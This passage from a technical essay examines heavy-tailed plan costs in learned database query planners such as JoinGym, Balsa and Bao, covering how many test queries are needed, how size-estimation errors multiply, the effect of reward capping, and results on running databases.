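The line must bend downwards somewhere beyond p99, though. If it stayed straight, the worst of 660 queries would have a cost multiple of about 600 million, which by itself would raise the mean to around 900,000. The reported mean is 18,000, so the worst plan in an average run had a cost multiple of at most 12 million. According to *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), a tail is fatter than an exponential and thinner than a power law if its curve bends downwards with both axes logarithmic but upwards with only the vertical axis logarithmic. This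 reading of the curve is rough because the published quantiles are averages over ten planners, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from p99.

### What counts as a heavy tail

So far, "heavy tail" has meant that rare values are large enough to dominate the mean. Mathematicians use a stricter definition, and Nair and colleagues observe that different research communities attach different meanings to the term. Their own comparison is with the exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor for every unit added to x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution:

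lim sup P(X > x) / e^(−μx) = ∞ as x → ∞, for every μ > 0

An equivalent condition is that E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0. Several narrower classes lie inside this one, and *Two-node queueing network with a heavy-tailed random input* (2013) sets out how they relate:

- A distribution is long-tailed if P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) approaches 1. Once a cost is known to be enormous, it almost certainly exceeds the next threshold as well.
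- It is subexponential if P(X₁ + X₂ > x) approaches 2 P(X > x) for two independent copies of X. When two costs have a huge sum, one of them usually supplies nearly all of it.
- It is regularly varying if P(X > x) is a power x^(−k) multiplied by a factor that changes very slowly, so that it resembles a power law far out.

Every regularly varying distribution is subexponential, every subexponential one is long-tailed, and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed. Wang and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" and "long-tailed" interchangeably, as is common outside mathematics.

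JoinGym's cost multiples are not heavy-tailed under the strict definition, which concerns how P(X > x) behaves as x goes to infinity. The benchmark has finitely many queries, each with finitely many plans, so there is a largest possible cost multiple. Beyond it, P(X > x) is zero, and so is the ratio in the definition. The same holds for any finite benchmark.

The comparison with an exponential is still useful over the range that the benchmark covers. An exponential distribution with a p90 of 20 has a p95 of 26 and a p99 of 40, whereas TD3 with prioritised replay had a p95 of 540 and a p99 of 330,000. Its tail is far heavier than exponential in that range, which is enough to make the mean unreliable.

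A large standard deviation is weaker evidence. It shows that some values lie far from the mean, but not that they are rare or that the distribution is heavy-tailed. Planner A has only two possible cost multiples, and a planner with half its plans at 20,000 has disasters that are not rare. Both have a standard deviation of about 10,000, yet neither distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The standard deviation of a finite sample is always finite, and a distribution without a heavy tail could produce one of any size.

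A plot with logarithmic axes can also make other distributions look like a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot, and at that sample size their statistical test did not rule out a power law for any of them. In their tests of a method for finding where a power law begins, they needed about 1,000 values in the tail for good results. The worst 5 per cent of JoinGym's test set is 33 queries, which is enough to show that disasters happen and are enormous, but not to identify the mathematical form of the tail.

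### How many test queries are enough?

None of these statistics can reveal a disastrous query that isn't in the sample. If a planner fails disastrously on a share p of queries, the probability that n independently drawn test queries include no such failure is (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability for several test set sizes. The smallest, 19 queries, is the size of the Join Order Benchmark test set in both *Delta* and *FOSS*.

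| Test queries | One failure in 100 | One failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 113 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 660 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

JoinGym's 660 test queries will almost certainly reveal a failure that affects one query in 100, but they are more likely than not to miss one that affects one in 1,000. The 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark miss the rarer failure with probability 0.89, even if all of them are used for testing. That probability could be higher, because queries from the same template may succeed or fail together, which would make them equivalent to fewer than 113 independent draws. Training ten planners and testing them all on the same queries doesn't help, because all ten tests lack the same kinds of query.

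A test of n queries with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit is about one in 220 for 660 queries and one in 38 for 113. With 19 queries, a planner that fails on one query in seven could still plausibly pass.

Missing the failure also distorts the mean. Suppose one query in 1,000 has a cost multiple of 10 million and the rest have 1.2, so the true mean is about 10,000. In about half of all tests with 660 queries, the mean would be 1.2. The others would contain at least one disaster and have a mean of 15,000 or more, so no test of that size could come close to the true value. Chance differences in which samples include a disaster may also help explain why validation means predicted test means so poorly in JoinGym.

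Measuring a failure rate takes far more queries than detecting a failure. Huang (2013), in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization*, judges such estimates by their relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability p. If the estimate is the fraction of n queries that fail, its relative error is about 1/√(np). Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 100,000 queries. With 660 queries, the typical error is larger than the rate.

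Importance sampling can reduce that number. The evaluator draws more of the cases that are likely to fail, then gives each of them less weight to correct for the imbalance. For a query planner, this could mean testing more queries with the joins and filters that led to the worst plans in validation. The approach depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide where to test more, but they point out that the pilot can miss a rare, serious outcome, leaving too few such cases in the main test. They protect against this by mixing the targeted sample with a broader one. A planner's evaluator would also have to keep some ordinary queries in the test, in case the worst plans come from queries that caused no trouble in validation.

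## Where do the disastrous plans come from?

A planner can only choose a disastrous plan if the query has disastrous join orders. How bad those orders are depends on the data and the query, not the planner. How often a JoinGym policy picks one also depends on its training, including the query encoding, the reward and the training queries.

Wang and colleagues blame the tail mainly on the encoding and list weak generalisation as a separate challenge. They don't connect the tail with the cap on the reward or with the way size errors multiply. Those links are inferences from their formula and results, and from older work on conventional planners.

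### Size errors multiply from join to join

A conventional planner estimates the size of an intermediate result from the estimated sizes of its inputs, so an error in an early join carries over into every later one. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis (1991), in *On the Propagation of Errors in the Size of Join Results*, worked out the arithmetic for queries that join every table on the same column, such as a film number. If a film has 3 rows in one table, 4 in another and 5 in a third, joining the tables produces 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 rows for that film. Because the row counts multiply, so do the errors:

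actual rows / estimated rows = (1 + d₀)(1 + d₁) … (1 + d_N)

Here N is the number of joins, and d is the relative error, (actual count − estimate) / estimate, for that film in each of the N + 1 tables. If the film has 50 per cent more rows than estimated in each of six tables, the result has 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 times as many rows as estimated.

Ioannidis and Christodoulakis point out that a value common in one table is often common in most of the others. A famous film, for example, probably has more cast entries, keywords and companies than an average film, so a planner that assumes average counts will underestimate all three, and errors in the same direction don't cancel.

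Estimates that are right on average don't prevent this. Suppose that in every table, half the films have 1.5 times the average number of rows and the other half have 0.5 times. A planner that assumes the average for every film has an average error of zero in each table. If the same films are the common ones everywhere, the result is larger than estimated by a factor of

(1.5^k + 0.5^k) / 2

for k tables. That is 1.25 for two tables, 3.8 for five and 29 for ten. If the common films in one table were the rare ones in another, joining those two would give 0.75 times the estimate instead. Averaged over every way of matching common and rare films, the error is zero, but a real database has only one of those matchings. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis therefore recommend limiting the largest error in each table, not the average error.

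In 2015, Leis and colleagues measured how these errors grew on the film database, using more than 100,000 estimates from five database systems. The table gives the share of estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Joins | PostgreSQL | Best system tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

Estimates for single tables were much better. PostgreSQL's median error factor was 1.00 and its 95th percentile was 6.1, although the worst estimate was wrong by a factor of 207. The systems mostly underestimated the sizes of joins because they treated related conditions, such as an actor's birthplace and a film's country, as independent. The direction of the error depends on the workload, though. Leis and colleagues report in their 2025 retrospective that planners tend to overestimate on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models.

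### A model with independent errors

Errors don't need to point in the same direction to produce a heavy tail. Suppose that each join makes the actual size differ from the estimate by a random factor, independent of the other joins. Let the factor be log-normal with a median of 1 and a typical size of 3, so that about two thirds of the factors lie between 1/3 and 3. The logarithm of the combined factor then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n × ln 3 after n joins, which gives

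median = 1

mean = exp(n (ln 3)² / 2)

p99 = exp(2.326 × √n × ln 3)

where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations above its centre that 99 per cent of a bell curve stays below.

| Joins | Median | Mean | p99 | Share of the mean from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 13 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 166 | 71% |
| 9 | 1 | 228 | 2,100 | 95% |
| 16 | 1 | 15,600 | 27,500 | 99.7% |

The median ratio of actual to expected result size stays at 1 because underestimates and overestimates are equally common. The mean rises because a result 100 times larger than expected adds 99 to the sum, while one 100 times smaller subtracts less than 1. After nine joins, the mean depends almost entirely on a few extreme cases, even though no single join was unusual.

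A typical error factor of 3 per join is mild compared with real systems. It would put only 4, 14 and 23 per cent of estimates off by a factor of ten or more after one, two and three joins. A typical factor of about 5 gives 16, 32 and 42 per cent, which matches PostgreSQL for one and two joins but is too low for three. Errors in the same direction could explain the difference, since they grow faster than independent ones. If every join in a query had the same error factor, four joins would produce as wide a spread as sixteen joins with independent errors.

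### From wrong sizes to expensive plans

The model describes errors in size estimates, not the resulting slowdowns, and many of these errors do no harm. When Leis and colleagues gave PostgreSQL exact row counts instead of its own estimates, most queries sped up by less than a factor of two or not at all. But with its own estimates, 5.3 per cent of queries took 10 to 100 times as long as with exact counts, and another 5.3 per cent took more than 100 times as long.

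An estimation error matters only if it changes which plan the optimizer chooses. In the American and German film queries, PostgreSQL estimated 1,047 rows for an intermediate result that had about 303,000. Despite this nearly 300-fold error, the plan for the American query was still fairly good. Leis and colleagues found that in other queries even slight errors had disastrous consequences.

For most of the queries that timed out in 2015, PostgreSQL had expected a very small input and chosen a nested-loop join, which compares every row of one input with every row of the other. This works well for a handful of rows but takes extremely long if the input turns out to be large.

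Policies in JoinGym don't choose join algorithms, and their rewards use exact row counts, so they don't inherit PostgreSQL's errors. But a policy still has to predict, from the encoding alone, which joins will stay small. If the first join of a new query produces 50 times as many rows as it did for similar training queries, the later joins start from a table 50 times as large, unless a filter removes the excess.

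There is some evidence that size errors can lead to disastrous plans without reinforcement learning. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested a conventional method that estimates sizes from average match rates. Its mean cost multiple was 7.8 × 10⁴⁹ on the training queries that supplied those averages, even higher than on the test queries. The method used no reward, so reward capping can't explain the failure, and neither can unfamiliar queries, since it occurred on the training set.

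### How steeply costs rise past the best plan

Wang and colleagues plotted the total row counts of different join orders for one query, sorted from lowest to highest. The count jumps sharply just past the optimum, and they call this jump the key challenge of query optimization. A single plot can't show how often such jumps occur, though they describe the query as representative.

The invented query about German films is small enough to work through in full. It has 14 left-deep join orders without Cartesian products, which form seven pairs because swapping the first two tables doesn't change the cost.

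| First join | Third table | Total rows | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and links | films | 124 | 1 |
| Films and links | companies | 134 | 1.08 |
| Companies and links | cast | 920 | 7.4 |
| Films and links | cast | 1,130 | 9.1 |
| Films and cast | links | 2,080 | 17 |
| Cast and links | companies | 20,880 | 168 |
| Cast and links | films | 21,080 | 170 |

Two of the seven pairs are nearly tied for the lowest cost, and the next has seven times that cost. A planner that starts with the best join but then adds the wrong table already incurs this sevenfold increase. In the two worst pairs, the first join produces about 95 per cent of all the rows. Because a plan's cost is a sum, one huge intermediate result can ruin the plan however good the other choices are.

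Larger queries have more chances for such a mistake and more join orders to choose from. The largest template in JoinGym has more than 10¹⁵ left-deep orders and 10²³ bushy ones. Leis and colleagues also studied the costs of random join orders in 2015, but they reported in a retrospective that a data-handling error had made that paper's join-enumeration results incorrect, and that they had corrected them in the 2018 version.

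### Queries that look alike but need different plans

A policy can avoid disastrous join orders only if it can identify them from its input. JoinGym's encoding records, for example, that a filter keeps 5 per cent of companies, but not which companies they are or how many films they made. Reinforcement learning researchers call this partial observability because the agent doesn't observe everything that determines its reward.

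Wang and colleagues consider some loss of information unavoidable, because only the contents of the tables fully determine the row counts, and a policy can't take millions of rows as input. How best to compress a table into a short vector remains an open question. Neo and Balsa share this problem with JoinGym, since they describe filters by the same selectivities.

The policy doesn't receive the sizes of its own intermediate results either. After each join, the state records which columns the plan has joined and which tables it has used, but no row counts. This is realistic for a planner that fixes the whole plan before execution. But if the first join produces an enormous result, the state doesn't show that when the policy chooses the next join.

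Missing information doesn't always lead to bad plans. The policy can't distinguish Germany from the invented country with the same encoding but ten times as many films. It loses almost nothing as a result, because using the invented country's best plan for both gives cost multiples of 1 and 1.08. Large losses occur when no single plan is good for all the queries with the same encoding, or when training favours a plan that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous.

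### The reward cap

JoinGym's reward can favour that kind of plan. The reward for a join that produces c rows is (B/H − min(c, 100B)) / 100B, where B is the lowest possible total row count and H is the number of joins in a bushy plan. The table shows the reward for one join in a query with eight joins.

| Rows produced | Reward | Reward without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| B/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10B | −0.099 | −0.099 |
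| 100B | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| 1,000,000B | −0.999 | −10,000 |

A join that produces 100 times the optimal total therefore earns the same reward as one that produces a million times the optimal total. The return for a plan with eight joins can't fall below 0.01 − 8 = −7.99, which is what a cost multiple of 800 would earn without the cap.

The cap can reverse the ranking of two plans. A plan with two joins of 100B rows each has about 200 times the optimal cost and a return of about −1.99. A plan with one join of 1,000,000B rows and otherwise small joins has a million times the optimal cost, but its return is about −0.99. Training would favour the second plan, although its cost is 5,000 times as high.

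This matters most when the policy can't distinguish between queries. Suppose 100 queries have nearly the same encoding, so the policy must use one plan for all of them. Plan X is optimal for 99 of them, but a single huge join makes its cost a million times the optimum for the last. Plan Y has a cost of 50 times the optimum for every query, and none of its joins exceeds the cap.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
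|---|---|---|
| Average cost multiple | 10,001 | 50 |
| Average with the cap | about 2 | 50 |

A policy that minimised the true average cost would choose Y. One that maximised JoinGym's reward would choose X, and so would one that minimised CVaR at 5% on the capped costs, which is about 21 for X and 50 for Y. A planner that chose X would be excellent on 99 per cent of queries but have an enormous mean cost.

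The cap does make training more stable. Without it, a plan that costs 10²⁵ times the optimum would produce a return of about −10²³, and that one episode could overwhelm what the network had learned from the others. Wang and colleagues don't discuss how the cap might affect the tail.

The published results fall well within the range where it could. Every template has fewer than 20 joins, so any plan with a cost multiple above 2,000 must contain at least one join above the cap. Every p99 on the test queries is in the hundreds of thousands or higher. For plans that bad, the reward depends mainly on how many joins exceed the cap and hardly at all on how far they exceed it.

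The cap can't be the whole explanation, because the reward still penalises bad joins. A join above the cap lowers the return by a full point, while raising a plan's cost multiple from 1 to 5 lowers it by only 0.04. A network that predicts returns must be wrong by roughly a whole point to prefer such a join to a good one, which is a very large error on this scale. The cap also applied to every training query, yet some policies had learned to avoid nearly all disasters on those queries.

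### Good training results don't carry over

The clearest example is DQN with prioritised replay, planning bushy joins without Cartesian products. These are its cost multiples in Wang and colleagues' tables:

| Queries | p90 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.4 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Validation | 13 | 220 | 310,000 |
| Test | 25 | 1,100 | 750,000 |

From training to test, the p90 rises by a factor of 6, the p95 by a factor of about 120 and the p99 by a factor of nearly 14,000. The test p99 is imprecise, with a standard error of 410,000, but the validation p99 is also thousands of times the training value. The average policy avoided disaster on at least 99 per cent of the training queries, so good plans existed and the network could represent them. It failed to find equally good plans for new queries from the same templates.

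Some disastrous plans did occur in training. The mean was 27,000 even though the p99 was 55, so nearly all of the mean must have come from the worst 20 or so of the 1,980 queries. The standard error was 26,000, which means that one of the ten runs accounts for more than 90 per cent of the total.

Fitting the training queries better didn't reduce the tail on new ones. Across the nine variants in this setting, the training p99 ranges from 55 to 40,000, but the test p99 only from 330,000 to 750,000. DQN with prioritised replay has the lowest training p99 and the highest test p99. PPO and SAC had a heavy tail even on the training queries, with a p99 in the tens of thousands.

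In this setting, all nine variants also had a lower p90 and p95 on the validation queries than on the test queries. This is odd because both sets consist of new queries and the split was random. Two of the nine had a higher p99 in validation. Wang and colleagues put the gap between validation and test at about twofold for the p90 and tenfold for the p95. Chance may explain much of it. For DQN with prioritised replay, 5 per cent of validation queries exceeded a cost multiple of 220. Interpolating between the test quantiles on logarithmic axes suggests that about 6.7 per cent of test queries did. With 660 queries in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of 1.7 points is unremarkable. Where the quantiles rise this steeply, a few extra hard queries can multiply one of them by five. All nine variants used the same split, so they would all show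 the same bias.

The gap between training and new queries is far too large for that explanation. One likely reason is that 60 training queries per template cover only a small part of what can vary. The template for production notes has six columns that can be filtered, giving 64 possible combinations. If all were equally likely, the chance that a given test query's combination appeared in none of the 60 training queries would be (63/64)⁶⁰, or about 39 per cent. The true figure will differ somewhat because Wang and colleagues discarded searches with no results. Counting the different values that each filter can take would make a match even less likely.

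Policies can still do well on many unfamiliar queries because useful patterns recur. Wang and colleagues show a query whose join graph contains that of a smaller query from another template, and the best plans for the two share a whole subtree. But queries from a single template can need different plans, so a policy has to identify the right training query to imitate.

Wang and colleagues think the encoding is why this fails so badly in the tail. They write that the gap widens towards the higher quantiles, probably because the long tail is "exactly where partial observability is more pronounced". This could still be right even though the training p99 was low and the training queries had the same incomplete encoding. Few training queries are likely to share exactly the same vector of selectivities, so a network can use the vector to identify each query and memorise a good plan for it without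 learning what makes the plan good. A new query may have almost the same selectivities as a memorised one but very different data behind them. The missing information would then do little damage in training but a lot in the test.

Training on too few queries could produce the same pattern even with a perfect encoding. Leis and colleagues warn that learned planners are prone to overfitting on the Join Order Benchmark because its database is small and it has few queries. JoinGym has many more queries, but they use the same database.

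Two experiments could help separate these explanations. One would keep the 60 queries per template and add information to the encoding, such as the exact number of rows that each pair of tables produces. If the encoding is the main problem, the test tail should shrink. This experiment would take little compute because JoinGym's stored row counts remain valid for any encoding. The other would keep the encoding and train on many more queries per template, which would require computing new row counts. Repeating either experiment with a higher cap would also show how much of the remaining tail comes from the reward.

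## Do learned planners on running databases fail in the same way?

JoinGym never executes a plan, so its results can include plans that would take too long to run in practice. At the 99th percentile, TD3 with prioritised replay chooses a plan that produces 330,000 times as many rows as the best one. If the best plan took one second and running time was proportional to row count, the chosen plan would take almost four days. Researchers who measure running times therefore set a timeout, after which the database abandons the query. With a timeout of 450 seconds, no plan for that query could be recorded as more than 450 times slower than the best one.

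When a timeout stops a query, the recorded running time is censored, meaning that it is only a lower bound on the true value. Censoring also affects training. In *Can Learned Query Optimizers Adapt Across DBMS Architectures?*, Hong and Marcus (2026) moved Balsa to DuckDB, an analytical database with no built-in timeout for individual queries. They had to add one before Balsa could safely try out plans, and they adapted the training to account for censored running times.

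Two other differences from JoinGym affect the comparison. Most running-time studies compare a learned planner with the database's existing planner, not with the best possible plan, so a ratio of 1 means that the learned plan is as fast as PostgreSQL's, which may be poor. The learned planners also influence which join algorithm the database uses and how it reads each table, so they can make mistakes that a JoinGym policy can't.

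### New queries, new templates and new data

In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2024) tested five learned planners against PostgreSQL 12.5 under identical conditions. The planners were Neo, Balsa, Bao, HybridQO and LEON, which generates many candidate plans and learns to rank them. The tests used the 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark and 112 queries on the Stack data. They ran each query three times and kept the third measurement, when the relevant data was already in memory.

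They suspected that earlier results depended on which queries the researchers had reserved for testing, so they split the queries in three ways:

- Leave-one-out splits put one query from each template in the test set, so the planner has already trained on queries with the same joins. JoinGym's split is of this kind, though with far more training queries.
- Random splits ignore the templates.
- Base-query splits reserve whole templates for testing, so the planner has never trained on those exact sets of joins.

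On the leave-one-out splits of the Join Order Benchmark, PostgreSQL, Bao and HybridQO executed the test queries in about 30 seconds each. Bao took 8.5 seconds longer than PostgreSQL to plan them, which made it 25 per cent slower overall. Neo took 93 seconds and Balsa 134, roughly three and four times as long as PostgreSQL. LEON's plans ran in 58 seconds, but LEON took 9.6 hours to choose them.

These totals don't show how slow the worst plans were. The test set has 33 queries, so Balsa's extra 100 seconds could come from one very slow plan or from three extra seconds on every query. Neo and Balsa were two to three times faster on the random splits than on the supposedly easier leave-one-out splits. PostgreSQL's execution time hardly changed between the two, which suggests that a few difficult queries account for much of the difference.

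The timeouts are better evidence of disasters. On the random splits, LEON timed out on two queries, each in a different split. On one base-query split, Neo timed out on three test queries, and Balsa timed out on 15 queries across the training and test sets, or 13 per cent of the benchmark. Balsa's failures on that split were therefore not rare. On Stack, Neo, Balsa and LEON all had many timeouts, and HybridQO had some on the random split. A timeout gives no upper limit on the slowdown, so the severity of these failures is unknown.

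The planners that rely more on PostgreSQL's own planner did better. Bao only switches some of PostgreSQL's options on or off, and HybridQO chooses among plans that PostgreSQL produces from hints. Both usually stayed close to PostgreSQL's total on the Join Order Benchmark. Neo and Balsa build the whole plan themselves, so their plans can be far from any that a conventional planner would consider. They also took 20 to 85 hours to train, compared with about two for Bao.

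Lehmann and colleagues also describe the encoding problem that Wang and colleagues blame for JoinGym's tail. They recommend richer encodings but didn't test whether these would prevent the timeouts.

One of their experiments tests how Bao performs when the data changes after training, a risk that JoinGym leaves out. They deleted half of the films and all the rows that depended on them, trained Bao on the smaller database, and ran it on the full one. They compared it with a Bao model trained on the full database.

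Query 31c took 8.4 seconds instead of 0.35, which is 24 times as long. Query 17a took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7, which is only 4.5 times as long but a larger loss in seconds. Of the four models trained on the smaller database, one timed out on query 16b and the other three were about 19 seconds slower than the comparison model. The largest reported improvements were much smaller, at 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3 times. One would expect this lopsided pattern from a heavy tail, but the evidence comes from only a handful of queries.

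A large slowdown ratio is not always a serious failure. PostgreSQL uses a genetic algorithm to search for plans when a query has 12 or more tables. When Lehmann and colleagues switched it off, query 24b became almost ten times slower, but it had taken only 28 milliseconds before, so the change added about a quarter of a second.

PostgreSQL was ahead of the learned planners in almost all of these experiments. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) reports a similar result for one component of a planner, the model that predicts a plan's cost. It compares seven learned models with a traditional one, and the traditional model often still led to better choices, including better join orders. But the 2024 ranking may already be out of date. The same three researchers have since developed GenJoin, a learned planner that outperforms the classical one, according to *SIGMOD 2026*, an announcement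 from their university, ZHAW.

### A faster total with many slower queries

Lee and colleagues designed RELOAD to reduce slowdowns on individual queries. It extends existing learned planners such as Balsa with two changes to their training.

The first change is a form of prioritised replay. After the database executes a plan, RELOAD divides it into subplans that each end in a join and stores them separately. It then samples these subplans for further training in proportion to a weight:

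weight = 0.5 × prediction error + 0.5 × recency

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. The planner therefore trains more often on recent subplans and on those whose running times it predicted badly.

The second change uses model-agnostic meta-learning to give the network better starting weights, mainly to shorten training. RELOAD groups the training queries by complexity. Starting from one shared set of weights, it takes a few training steps on each group, then adjusts the shared weights so that those few steps work better across all the groups.

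RELOAD's reward is still the negative of the running time, so its objective doesn't give bad outcomes extra weight. RELOAD is meant to prevent them by learning the same objective more reliably.

Lee and colleagues count two kinds of failure during training. In a "plateau", the learned plan for a query is always slower than PostgreSQL's. In a "rebound", it is faster at first but later becomes slower. The table shows results on 26 queries from seven templates of the Join Order Benchmark that the planners had not trained on. LOGER is another learned planner, and LIMAO is a version of Balsa that stores what it has learned in reusable modules.

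| Planner | Plateaus | Rebounds | Queries affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Balsa with RELOAD | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| LIMAO | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| LIMAO with RELOAD | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer rebounds. Balsa had 12 rebounds without RELOAD and 4 with it, while plateaus went from 4 to 5. RELOAD seems to help a planner keep good plans it has already found, but not find good plans for queries it has never handled well.

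The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks. On 15 test queries from TPC-DS, RELOAD reduced the number of affected queries from 6 to 4 for Balsa and left it at 8 for LIMAO. The third benchmark had only three test queries, too few to conclude much from.

Balsa with RELOAD ran the 26 test queries in 36 per cent less total time than PostgreSQL, even though nine of them had a plateau or a rebound. No single query can have taken longer than that total, which was 64 per cent of PostgreSQL's, so these failures must have been moderate when measured in seconds. On the TPC-DS queries, the total was 2 per cent above PostgreSQL's, so no slowdown there can have been very large compared with the whole workload either.

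The ratios could still be large for short queries. If PostgreSQL needs 30 seconds for a test set, a query that normally takes 0.05 seconds could take 15 seconds, 300 times as long, and the total could still fall by 36 per cent. The counts of plateaus and rebounds don't include their sizes, so they can't show whether this happened. Balsa also uses timeouts during training, so the planner never learns how long its slowest plans would have run.

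Reducing the number of queries that slow down does not necessarily make the worst slowdowns less severe. In JoinGym, adding prioritised replay to DQN left the p90 almost unchanged and raised the p99 from 310,000 to 460,000. This doesn't conflict with RELOAD's result, because RELOAD uses a different version of replay and Lee and colleagues measured a different outcome. But the reduction from 16 affected queries to 9 is not evidence that RELOAD would shorten a tail like JoinGym's.

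### Reusing the settings that worked for similar plans

A test set of 26 queries has a 77 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects one query in 100. *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (Vasilenko, Demin and Boorlakov, 2025) ran 3,133 queries, all from 16 templates of the Join Order Benchmark, on openGauss. This database system's planner has the same kind of on/off settings as PostgreSQL's.

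Vasilenko and colleagues' method, LLM-PM, finds similar past plans and reuses the settings that worked for them, without training a planner. Each of the seven settings can forbid one join algorithm or one way of reading a table, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. For a large set of reference queries, they had already searched for the fastest combination by executing the resulting plans.

A new query then goes through these steps:

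1. The existing planner produces its default plan. An OpenAI language model converts the text of the plan into an embedding, a vector that should be close to the vectors of similar plans.
2. LLM-PM finds the 16 reference queries with the closest default plans and picks the combination of settings that worked best for the largest number of them, leaving out the default combination.
3. The existing planner makes a new plan with those settings, and LLM-PM finds the 16 closest optimised plans.
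4. If those 16 plans ran faster on average than the 16 plans closest to the default, LLM-PM uses the new settings. Otherwise it rejects them.

Vasilenko and colleagues tested on a tenth of the queries at a time and used the rest as references. As in JoinGym, a test query would almost always have had references from its own template.

Total running time fell by 21.1 per cent, compared with the 62.5 per cent possible if the best combination had been chosen for every query. On average, 20 per cent of the queries became faster, 20 per cent became slower and 60 per cent didn't change. The 90th percentile of running times fell by 24.7 per cent and the median by 2.1 per cent. The largest gains were among the slowest queries, while some groups of fast queries became slower. Many of the slowdowns therefore probably added little time, although quantiles can miss a few severe ones.

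They stopped any query that ran for more than 450 seconds. They also tested two simpler versions of the method, both without the final check. One replaced the embeddings with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one plan's text into another's.

| Method | Change in total time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing planner | none | 3 |
| Embeddings with the final check | −21.1% | 1 |
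| Embeddings without the final check | −16.1% | 5 |
| Edit distance without the final check | +64.4% | 87 |

Vasilenko and colleagues found fewer extreme cases with the full method than with the existing planner. One timeout in 3,133 queries is strong evidence that very long runs were rare on this workload. It doesn't show that large relative slowdowns were rare, because a one-second query could slow down 400-fold without timing out.

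The edit-distance version is the closest parallel to JoinGym's tail. About 97 per cent of its queries finished within the limit, yet total time rose by 64.4 per cent. If each timeout counted as 450 seconds, the 87 abandoned queries added nearly 11 hours. They would have taken longer without the limit, so the true increase would have been larger. However, this version was deliberately crude and was meant for comparison, not as a serious candidate for use.

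The results also show that the same planning choice can help on one database system and hurt on another. Forbidding nested-loop joins altogether speeds up this workload by more than 60 per cent on PostgreSQL, according to earlier studies that Vasilenko and colleagues cite. On openGauss, it made the workload about 50 per cent slower.

### The same query on different runs

In JoinGym, a trained policy that always takes its highest-rated join gives a query the same plan every time. Learned planners on real databases are not always that consistent. For its *LQO Evaluation*, DARELab, a group at the ATHENA research centre, tested seven learned planners on eight benchmarks with PostgreSQL 12.5. The project's code, athenarc's *Learned Optimizers Benchmarking Suite*, includes Neo, Balsa, Bao, LOGER and three others.

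Running times with Neo varied by up to 104 seconds between repeated runs. Bao and FASTgres, which both choose settings for PostgreSQL's planner, were far more stable because they chose the same settings each time. DARELab attributes the variation in planners like Neo to unreliable value models, the networks that predict how well a plan will perform.

The gap of 104 seconds is much more likely to come from different plans than from ordinary variation in execution. When Lehmann and colleagues ran each query of the Join Order Benchmark 50 times in a row, execution times fell by an average of 14.6 per cent from the first run to the second and by another 1 per cent from the second to the third, with no further trend after that.

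How serious the slowdown was depends on how long the query normally takes. An extra 104 seconds would make a one-second query take 105 times as long, but would not quite double the time of a two-minute query. If a timeout ended the slowest run, the real gap would be more than 104 seconds.

This variation makes a heavy tail harder to detect. A planner might choose a good plan for a query during testing and a terrible one for the same query a week later. Testing each query once would then miss some failures, even if the test set included every query that users run. Rerunning the chosen plan wouldn't reveal these failures, because the planner has to choose again for them to appear.

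The results also depended on when training stopped. DARELab found that a fixed limit on passes or queries often ended training while the planner was temporarily slower, which is consistent with the rebounds Lee and colleagues counted. Stopping when the prediction error levelled off was more reliable.

The learned planners could be much faster than PostgreSQL in total time. LOGER was up to 2.11 times as fast on the Join Order Benchmark, but the advantage was small or absent on the generated data of TPC-H and TPC-DS. Performance often fell sharply when the planners encountered new joins or changed data, as in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments.

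### Language-model agents that test join orders

In 2026, Liang, Marcus and colleagues at Databricks and the University of Pennsylvania tried a different use of language models in *Are LLM agents good at join order optimization?* They gave a language-model agent 15 attempts to improve the join order of each query in the Join Order Benchmark. After each attempt, the agent used the running time and the sizes of the intermediate results to choose the next order. The benchmark's film data is small for a system like Databricks, so the team copied every row ten times.

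The agent improved 80 per cent of the queries. Their geometric mean speedup over the standard Databricks planner was 1.288 times, and the 90th percentile of running times fell by 41 per cent. The agent did better than the standard planner did with exact row counts.

None of these results could show a disastrous plan, because the system stopped each attempt once it had run as long as the original plan and kept only the fastest order. Any order that finished was therefore at least about as fast as the original. The agent may have proposed terrible join orders, but trying each one took no longer than running the original plan once more.

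This search takes up to 15 extra executions per query, so it only makes sense for a query that will run many times. A database normally has a few hundred milliseconds to choose a join order, which Liang and colleagues consider too little time to consult a language model. Their results show how well an agent can search for a better plan, but they don't show how well it would plan a new query on the first attempt.

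The team's follow-up gives running times for individual queries. These are the three that Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *How Do LLM Agents Think Through SQL Join Orders?*, examine in detail:

| Query | Tables | Standard planner | Agent's best order | Ratio |
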